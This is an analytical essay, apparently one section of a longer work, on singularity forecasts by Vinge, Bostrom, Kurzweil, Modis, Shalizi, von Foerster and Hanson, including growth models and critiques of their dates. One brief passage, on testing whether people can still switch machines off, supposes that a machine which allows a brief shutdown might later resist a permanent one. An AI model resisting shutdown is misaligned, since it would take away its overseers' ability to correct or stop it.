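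Predicting the result requires knowing the goal. The rules of chess define winning, and everyone knew that IBM had built Deep Blue to win. So steven0461 limits the claim to cases where people can predict what a superintelligence's goals will be. Arbital suggests that people could still infer something without knowing the goals. If they found a huge alien machine, they might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity and conclude that intelligent beings had designed it, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

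Confidence about the result also depends on Deep Blue having a weaker opponent. If two equally strong programs play each other, a spectator can't predict the moves or the winner. A world with several rival superintelligences might be more like a game between equals.

### What might stay predictable

Bostrom went further in his 1998 comment on Vinge, arguing that people could already predict some things about the world after superintelligence with reasonable confidence. He based his own predictions on goals, competition and physics.

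In his argument from goals, Bostrom said that people would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence their values. A superintelligence with advanced technology could then make the world conform to those values. There might be only a few sets of values that the most influential people at the time were likely to hold, and each would lead towards its own end state. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", since the future would run along one of a few tracks. If several independent agents competed instead, he expected economic reasoning to predict part of their behaviour. He also expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so he doubted Vinge's view that alien civilisations are merely too strange to notice.

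The argument from goals is the weakest of these. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and the field of AI alignment exists largely because that mistake looks so easy to make. He also admitted that knowing the values might not reveal much. If a superintelligence valued pleasure, for example, it could be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would contain the most of it, and harder still to imagine what living there would be like. We can still make the limited prediction that a capable agent will probably get whatever it wants, and that for many goals it will want energy and materials first.

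Physics sets firmer limits. Vinge had suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if a person could state it and measure success objectively. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied with examples of goals that no intelligence could reach, and Vinge accepted that they were good examples. Even a superintelligence presumably could not send a signal faster than light.

Vinge's supporters often said that a superhuman mind would be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that insects predict people quite well in the terms that matter to them. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice and cockroaches have lived off humanity for a very long time. Similarly, people might predict the simpler parts of superhuman behaviour without following the thinking behind it. This is fair, but such predictions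 can be of little use, since avoiding large animals helps a butterfly escape a child with a net but doesn't protect it from a farmer ploughing up the meadow.

Bostrom also objected that if people could not find out anything about what comes after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help. That doesn't prove the thesis of total unpredictability false, since the truth may be unwelcome, but it does show that hardly anyone fully believes it. People who work on making AI safe, or who campaign to stop it, are relying on some link between what people do beforehand and what happens afterwards. Vinge himself said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

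### A milder claim

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, hoping to have it properly examined. Thirteen commented, including Bostrom. Vinge noticed that they most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human abilities at all. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that stopped clever people from thinking further.

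Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument". His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was ready to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had also come to see how a superhuman might be fairly easy to imagine. Most human mental activity is unconscious, and a superhuman's unconscious mind could handle vast amounts of information while its conscious mind was no deeper than a person's. It would seem like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity*, a post to the email discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to this version.

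The milder claim is much more plausible, but it no longer describes a horizon. In an earlier email, Hanson had observed that predictions always get harder as the gap between the forecast and the event grows, whatever the dates. The claim that foresight fails past one special date is much stronger. If it is true, a forecast made ten years before superintelligence about the year after it arrives should be far worse than an ordinary eleven-year forecast. If foresight merely fades faster than it used to, people can still predict a little way ahead.

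### Whether anyone could turn back

The claim about no return has less to do with knowledge. The geometry of space and time guarantees that nothing returns from a black hole, but technology has no such strict guarantee. People can stop using an invention or ban it, though it is hard to forget it or to do without it once they depend on it. Eight billion people could not go back to hunting and gathering because most of them would starve. Yet an irreversible change in technology need not fix what happens next. The thousands of years since the first farms have held an enormous range of outcomes, while a traveller who crosses a black hole's horizon has only one.

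In the same email discussion as Finney, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996, because the world's existing computers were by then enough for a singularity if someone wrote the right program. He thought he could write it himself in five to ten years with the help of a "Manhattan Project". Even if he was right about the computers, people could still have chosen not to write the program, so his argument doesn't show that a singularity had become unavoidable.

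Vinge's argument about competition comes closer, since it gives a reason nobody would stop. But the argument is about incentives, which change when governments reach agreements or a disaster frightens everyone.

The closest equivalent to a horizon is probably the point at which people can no longer switch off or correct a machine more capable than they are. They might pass it without knowing, because they would find out only by trying, and they might not try for years. They would resemble the scientists in Visser's laboratory, whose readings were all normal, except that they could run tests. Switching systems off now and then and checking that they stay off is a local measurement of the kind that can detect an apparent horizon. The result would not be conclusive, because a machine that allowed a brief shutdown today might resist a permanent one later.

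Visser's point about the future also applies to Altman's 2025 claim that humanity is past the event horizon. The claim is a forecast about everything people might still do. A treaty, a war or a long technical failure could later show that there had been a way back.

### Whether the crossing feels like anything

A traveller crosses a very large black hole's horizon without noticing, but a small black hole kills the traveller before they reach the horizon. Whether the comparison suggests that people would miss the singularity therefore depends on which kind of black hole the singularity resembles. Vinge's hard takeoff, which lasts a few hundred hours, is like the small one. His soft takeoff is more like the large one, because each year is only slightly stranger than the last. Using the comparison to argue that people have already crossed without noticing assumes that the takeoff was soft.

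Brand used the tides to make almost the opposite point. He thought people in 1999 could feel the future pulling at them, with some parts of them resisting more than others, and he called the result "a kind of dismemberment". He thought society might split too, as those closest to new technology went over the horizon and out of everyone else's sight. This is a vivid account of what rapid change is like, but it depends on strong tides outside the horizon. An unnoticed crossing depends on weak ones, and no single black hole has both for the same traveller.

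Michael Lorrey, another member of the 1998 email discussion, thought that nobody would ever reach the singularity. People who approached it would become more intelligent, so they would see further ahead, still think of themselves as ordinary humans, and find the incomprehensible part still in front of them. To someone who knew much less about technology, they might already be on the far side. The horizon at sea also moves with the ship and is in a different place for every ship, whereas a black hole's horizon doesn't retreat when someone flies towards it.

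Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might reasonably call the change a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, which the human mind might not be flexible enough to absorb. His other reason was that a horizon suggests the same person before and after. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child, and thought the difference too great to call the child an enhanced embryo, even though the growth is continuous. The embryo cannot notice this change as it happens, and the child does not remember it.

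## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating growth in computing

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would make most of the future impossible to predict. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that read print and recognise speech, thinks people can use trends in computing to predict much of it, including when it will happen. He has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass for human in conversation by 2029, and since 2005 that the singularity will come around 2045.

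### The law of accelerating returns

Both dates come from the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil proposed in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) starts from a feedback loop in which an evolutionary process uses the methods it has produced to make the next ones, so better methods arrive sooner. The first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology continues the process at a faster pace, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he noted that engineers designed the first computers on paper but now use computers to work out many details of their successors.

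Investment creates a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more useful for its price, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself should rise.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technique follows an S-curve, in which improvement is slow, then rapid, then slow again as the technique nears its limit. But he argues that people find a new technique when an old one stalls, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reached the integrated circuit. He expected Moore's law, which covers only the integrated circuit, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

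Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of computing speed per dollar for 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

Kurzweil also offered a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then

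dW/dt = aW

where a is a constant, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate r, the equation becomes

dW/dt = ae^(rt)W

and its solution is an exponential inside another exponential:

W = W₀exp[(a/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

Kurzweil's printed solution mistakenly has t² in the exponent instead, but the curve he fits to the data does have this double exponential form.

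The model never justifies its most important assumption, that twice as much computing power yields new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. Suppose instead that the easy discoveries come first, so that the rate rises only with the square root of W. With steady spending, knowledge would then grow with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. The record of the 49 machines shows that growth kept up for a century, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that this loop caused it.

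### From computing power to dates

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil compared computers with the brain. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

His fitted curve for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. It reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ a second late in 2023. The essay's other dates follow in the same way, with the human race counted as ten billion brains.

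| Computing power | Price | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | one cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | one cent | 2059 |

As with Vinge's dates, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would change Kurzweil's dates only slightly. If the brain did a thousand times more computing than he supposed, the first date would move from 2023 to 2032.

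Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come from scanning brains in ever finer detail and copying how they work. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also predicted that by the end of the decade computers would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. He had a $20,000 bet on this with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such software.

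The objectors were right to doubt the method Kurzweil predicted, because today's leading systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text and other data, and hardly at all from brain scans. But his forecast of machines' abilities has held up far better than his forecast of how engineers would achieve them.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the further step in the book that leads to the date of 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all living human brains perform. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's machines would add a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil thought only the later increase would expand human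 intelligence deeply enough to count as the singularity.

AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, found it unclear why a billionfold excess should be the threshold, since doubling the world's stock of intelligence every year would surely be disruptive too. A billionfold excess makes more sense as an upper limit, by which something drastic should already have happened.

By Kurzweil's own figures, computing has also grown more slowly than he forecast. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and he allowed about thirteen years for them, or one every five months. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar had come to buy about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling every sixteen months. His 2001 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. In remarks quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates on his forecasts, he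 puts the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion times, which works out to a doubling every year and a half.

So computing has kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate has not kept rising. If each doubling takes sixteen months, 30 doublings would take forty years, and the threshold in the 2005 book would move from 2045 to the 2070s. Spending ten times as much would bring it forward by only four or five years. Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date, but he now describes the event as an expansion of human minds by "many millions-fold", a much lower threshold than a billion times all human intelligence.

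### Why people merge with the machines

Kurzweil (2006) defines the singularity as a "future period", rather than a single moment, in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. In his 2005 book, he calls it the culmination of a merger between people and their technology.

Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines because machines can keep gaining capacity while the brain's is fixed. An implant that started with a thousandth of the brain's computing power and doubled in power every year would match the brain after ten years, and would have a thousand times its power after twenty and a million times after thirty. He expected billions of microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to make the connection. By 2024 he was predicting that in the 2030s people would link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought,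 to computers in the cloud.

Kurzweil also uses the merger to answer an objection to the law itself, that progress would have to slow to human speed once it became too fast for people to follow. He replies that people will speed up too. He calls future machines human "even if they are not biological", because the new intelligence will grow out of human civilisation.

The computing data give this part of the argument little support, because they track the falling price of calculation, not how fast surgeons or tiny robots could connect a computer to living neurons. And if the artificial part of a mind is a million times larger than the biological part, it is hard to see what the biological part still contributes. Kurzweil seems to have recognized this difficulty. In an imaginary conversation in his 2005 book, a woman named Molly hears that the machines of 2048 will revere their biological ancestors,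 and concludes that she will be a "revered pet".

### A dated future and a hidden one

Vinge also based his dates on hardware, but he and Kurzweil differed on how much they could say about life after the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil predicts the price of computing power in 2059. He admits that in the 1980s he found it hard to see past the singularity, but says people can think abstractly enough to make "meaningful statements" about life beyond it. He is a little more cautious in his 2024 book, where he writes that nobody can describe life after the singularity with confidence.

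Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about the pace. Vinge thought that a runaway might follow the first superhuman machine within days. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between a human-level machine and the singularity, although he believes that such a machine will "necessarily soar past" human ability. Yudkowsky objects that a curve produced by human engineers should not hold once faster engineers arrive, and his objection applies to those sixteen years. Kurzweil answers that his formula predicts machines redesigning themselves ever faster. But the formula summarises twentieth-century data on what people did with the help of machines. It might also fit what machines do without people, but those data cannot show that it will.

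When Molly asks how she will know that the singularity has arrived, Kurzweil's character jokes that she will have a million emails in her in-box. Kurzweil's curve of computing growth provides no better way to tell.

### No special point on the curve

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many believers argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil agrees. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite", and in 2024 that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor, so Walsh's point is more a correction to the name than to the forecast. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses a similar version, a "surge" in which change is rapid but never close to infinite.

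A more serious difficulty is that an exponential looks the same from everywhere along it. Moving forward by s years only multiplies the curve by a constant:

x₀e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × x₀e^(kt)

If computing power doubles every year, then in any year it is twice what it was a year earlier and about a thousand times what it was ten years earlier. A graph scaled to fit the present level will look almost flat for most of its length and then rise steeply at the end. A graph drawn ten years later will have the same shape, but the part that looked steep on the earlier graph will now look almost flat.

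The technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. He first published the essay in the 2000s and reposted it twenty years later because he thought people were still making the same mistake. For example, Kurzweil wrote in a 2005 book that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, and in a 2024 book that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

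One of Kurzweil's parables suggests a good reply to Kelly. A lake's owner sees that doubling lily pads cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the lake and killed the fish. No point on the lily pads' growth curve is special, but the lake has a definite size. The human brain also has a definite capacity, even if nobody knows it exactly, and redrawing the graph does not change it. Kelly's argument therefore refutes the idea that the curve has a knee, but not a forecast that computers will reach a particular level by a particular year.

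The argument also applies only partly to a double exponential, because its doubling time keeps shrinking and an observer can use it to tell how far along the curve they are. This helps Kurzweil less than it could, because the doubling time has not kept shrinking since 2001.

Walsh adds that the shape of the curve depends on the measure. An exponential rise in intelligence becomes a straight line if its logarithm is plotted instead. Intelligence and progress have no natural unit, unlike computing speed, so it is hard to say what to count to check Kurzweil's forecast that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

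For some problems, the logarithm of computing power is a more useful measure of progress than computing power itself. Walsh notes that exponential improvement cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. Even when difficulty grows only exponentially, as with a puzzle of n pieces that takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, each doubling of computing power lets a machine handle just one more piece. Clever shortcuts often help, so this is no general barrier to AI, but a billion times more computing need not bring anything like a billion times more ability. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway improvement would follow.

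### The countdown chart

Kurzweil also tried to show that the law holds across the whole of history. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

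On these axes, a straight line of that slope means each gap is a fixed fraction of the time remaining until the present. If the fraction is one half, events fall 1,000 years ago, 500 years ago, 250 years ago and so on, with infinitely many before today. This growth is hyperbolic, not exponential, and it reaches infinity at whatever date the person drawing the chart chose as the present.

Kevin Drum, a writer for the *Washington Monthly*, showed the problem by extending the line on Kurzweil's chart, whose points stopped about thirty years before the present. The extended line put the singularity at the present day. Kevin Kelly reproduces Drum's version in *The Technium* and adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

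Kelly is probably right. Moving the chart's zero point from 2005 back to 1800 changes the age of a million-year-old event by about 0.02 per cent. Only the last few points shift noticeably, and the line still looks straight on a scale that covers billions of years. The chart therefore cannot be used to tell a singularity in 1800 from one in 2005 or 2045. It does show that the events people consider important are closer together in recent times, but this could be partly because people remember recent events in more detail.

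Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had chosen events to fit his trend. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. But the physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data for two articles of his own, and he described their weaknesses in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One list had come without dates, so Modis added them. Another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class, and it had since disappeared. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. The fifteenth list was an average that Modis had made from thirteen of the others.

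Modis accuses Kurzweil of boasting that he used fifteen "independent" sources. That is a little unfair as a description of the chapter containing the chart, where Kurzweil calls the lists "different" and labels two of them with Modis's name. But the defence against cherry-picking requires the lists to be independent, and they were not.

### Whether the curve must bend

Modis has a larger objection, which is that nothing real grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic function, the standard equation for an S-curve:

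X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. The growth rate depends on the current level and on how much room is left below the ceiling. Early on, there is so much room that the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% too high.

Modis then tries to calculate the ceiling. In his examples, the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to seem explosive, comes at about 7% to 13% of the final level, so at most a fourteenfold increase remains. He had earlier set a more generous limit of a hundredfold. Modis argues that if computing is at its knee, as Kurzweil claims, it must be fairly close to its ceiling.

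This seems wrong. Modis himself agrees that an exponential has no knee, and that where one appears to be depends on the scale of the graph. The apparent knee therefore can't be used to tell how far away the ceiling is.

Some of his forecasts have also failed. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. His latest example, an Intel processor, had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, though it is a different kind of processor. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, but it went well past that. Another of his examples, American oil production, seemed to be nearing the end of an S-curve. Then drilling companies learned to extract oil from shale, and annual output rose to new records, which is the kind of replacement Kurzweil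 describes.

Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Kurzweil agrees, since matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he expects growth to reach that limit after this century. They disagree only about how high computing power can rise before it levels off, and past growth is a poor guide to that.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis updates his first forecast some twenty years later and tests the two curves against events. An exponential trend predicted great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. But someone else might count the smartphone or the breakthrough in neural networks as a milestone. Given his own account of how the lists of milestones were compiled, the fact that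 he saw none is weak evidence against the exponential trend.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the LessWrong forum, makes the simpler and perhaps more damaging criticism that Kurzweil chose technologies that fit his law and left out those that do not. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that the law applied to "all of technology", but his 2024 version covers information technologies, such as computing. The narrower law is much easier to defend, but it makes the rest of the forecast depend on how far cheap computing can speed up everything else, including medicine and the microscopic machines that the merger requires.

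### The 2029 date in late 2026

When Kurzweil chose 2029, many people thought machines would never reach human level. Kurzweil notes that AI experts surveyed in 2018 still expected it around 2060. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the consensus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later went as low as 2026, which Kurzweil joked put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

In its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg reported the same month that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave about a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for a basic form of general machine intelligence, before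 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait, giving 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published that month.

These forecasts concern different achievements, most of them more demanding than passing for human in conversation. Even so, 2029 is now an ordinary forecast, which is a considerable success for Kurzweil's prediction, since few specialists took that date seriously when he chose it in 1999. His law gets less support, because the AI Futures Project drew mainly on signs that AI was already speeding up research at one company rather than on a comparison between computers and brains. If the project is right, the sixteen years Kurzweil leaves between human-level AI and the singularity may be the least secure part of his timetable.

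## The view that the singularity was the industrial revolution

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the singularity, which Vinge and Kurzweil both placed in the twenty-first century, is already over. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post, he wrote that "The Singularity has happened", that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it had ended by the close of 1918. He admitted that this was a "semi-crank pet notion", but at least two economists have endorsed it, and researchers can test part of it against estimates of past population and output.

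### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi listed six things that people expect of a future singularity and wrote "Check" after each. He gave almost no evidence, though evidence for most of them is easy to find.

His list starts with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it far. Thomas Malthus would be a good example. He argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply, shortly before British industry began to support many more people at a rising standard of living.

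Next comes a disorienting change in human life, including "our ecology, mentality and social organization". The economic historian Brad DeLong makes a fuller case for this in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). Before about 1800, he argues, the economy changed little over a century, so historians could treat it as the background to events. After that, economic change was fast enough to drive the rest of history. Most people had always spent their lives farming, weaving, digging or building. In the richest places, only a small and shrinking share now do such work, and they mostly control machines.

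Shalizi also listed the end of age-old limits of space and time. News usually took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship until 1866, when engineers laid a lasting telegraph cable that cut the time to minutes. The science fiction writer Terry Bisson, who also believed that the singularity had already happened, illustrated this with his mother's life. She grew up in a small Kentucky town thirty miles from the nearest city, which the family reached once a year by overnight steamboat. Two weeks before she died, her daughter phoned her from Thailand.

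The weakest item is people's willing fusion with machines. Factory workers had to keep pace with their machines, but they were not physically joined to them, as people would be with the robots Kurzweil describes in the brain's blood vessels. Working closely with a machine is too broad a test of fusion, because medieval weavers already did so at their looms.

The last two items are vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people, and the relentless expansion of those systems. Shalizi meant markets and modern bureaucracies, which he thought treat people as expendable, including the people who work in them. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, would replace "self-regulating market system" with "capital" but otherwise "wouldn't change a word". Shalizi wrote that these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", though some other writers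 count them as minds.

The list is a persuasive description of how much life changed, but it is less good at distinguishing the nineteenth century from earlier periods of change. Farming also transformed people's surroundings, habits and social order, and it led to states whose scribes recorded taxes and grain. A defender of Shalizi needs some reason to think that the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the adoption of farming.

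### When it ended

People who place the singularity in the past disagree about when it finished. When DeLong reposted his 2013 essay, he dated the singularity from 1776 to 1914. The essay describes a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life. He thought the change was far from complete, since only 5% of people lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year.

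Bisson saw technological change as an S-curve that began about 500 years ago with printing and the European voyages to the Americas, rose steeply around 1900, and had flattened by the time of the iPod. He regarded the iPod as a refinement of the wind-up gramophone, and the Boeing 777 as a refinement of the 1930s DC-3. Mason similarly thought that innovation had been slower over the previous half-century than in any other fifty-year period since the late eighteenth century.

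Bisson's transport examples are good, but he also wrote that computers would only ever tell people what people had told them to. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. His curve may have flattened for aeroplanes while another was still rising for computing.

### The doomsday formula

Economic growth since the industrial revolution has been far faster than in any earlier period. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) gives two possible explanations. Growth may have been accelerating all along, in which case the industrial revolution was just one stretch of a long curve, or a new kind of growth may have begun.

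The most famous such curve comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two colleagues began with a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate. If N is the population, this gives

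dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called this date "doomsday". They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The typical error was about 7%.

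The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

To check the formula against 1960, subtract 1960 from 2026.87, which leaves 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, so

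N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/64.1 ≈ 2.79 billion

The real population was about 3 billion, so the formula was 7% too low. The same calculation for later years gives the following.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions, roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | just over 8 |

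Since doomsday passed, the formula has given no population at all.

For three decades after the paper appeared, there were more people than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. But the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.7% in 1968 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By 1968, population was so far above the predicted level that the prediction did not overtake it until the mid-1990s.

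To stop the growth, von Foerster and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to a little over two children. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which he thinks von Foerster did not allow for. In 2024, the United Nations forecast that population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026).

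Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster never expected doomsday to arrive. In Rocha (2026), *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he argues that the formula was a tongue-in-cheek way to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

In a 2019 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander called 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He argued that the feedback between population and invention that Kremer modelled broke down when richer families began having fewer children. This is almost the reverse of Shalizi's account, because in Alexander's the industrial revolution was part of the lead-up to a singularity that never happened.

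The formula is also a problem for the first item on Shalizi's list. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. If a single curve runs through the nineteenth century, long-term extrapolation of population still worked during the supposed singularity and failed only when growth later slowed.

But population is a crude measure of what changed, because DeLong's break is mostly in what each person produces and how. Estimates for the early centuries are so rough that a smooth curve can fit them whatever happened in between. The formula is also clearly wrong far enough back, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

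### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson used total world output instead of population. For most of history this makes little difference, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, but output has grown much faster in the last two centuries. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted several curves to 54 estimates going back to two million BC. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A sequence of exponentials had an error of less than 2%, but it also had more constants to adjust.

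In Hanson's account, the economy spends most of its time in a "mode" with a fixed doubling time. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy and keeps growing at its own rate until it dominates. The simplest version just adds the modes together. In the version Hanson preferred, old output x and new output y combine as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The changeover is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero.

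| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Became dominant | Doubling time, simple sum | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear name | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The simple sum fits Shalizi's dating well, since industry becomes dominant fifteen years before his singularity ends in 1918. The preferred version doesn't fit, because it gives a value of only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, against 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. With those values, industry's share in setting the overall growth rate rises from a tenth to nine-tenths between about 1806 and 2234. The world would now be halfway through the change, which would end about three centuries after Shalizi's date.

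The evidence favours the simple sum. When Hanson fitted both versions to data from before 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version also implies that by 2020 output should have been growing at about 5.5% a year, fast enough to double in twelve or thirteen years, but the last doubling before 2020 took nineteen years.

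Either version makes it harder to speak of a single singularity. If any jump to a much faster mode of growth counts, farming was a singularity too, and there could be another. Hanson estimated that another jump like the earlier ones would probably come within a century and bring a doubling time of about two weeks. That estimate relies on the preferred version of the model and on only three earlier jumps, one of them from growth in animal brains to growth in human populations. The simple-sum version gives a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

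### Whether the nineteenth century broke with the past

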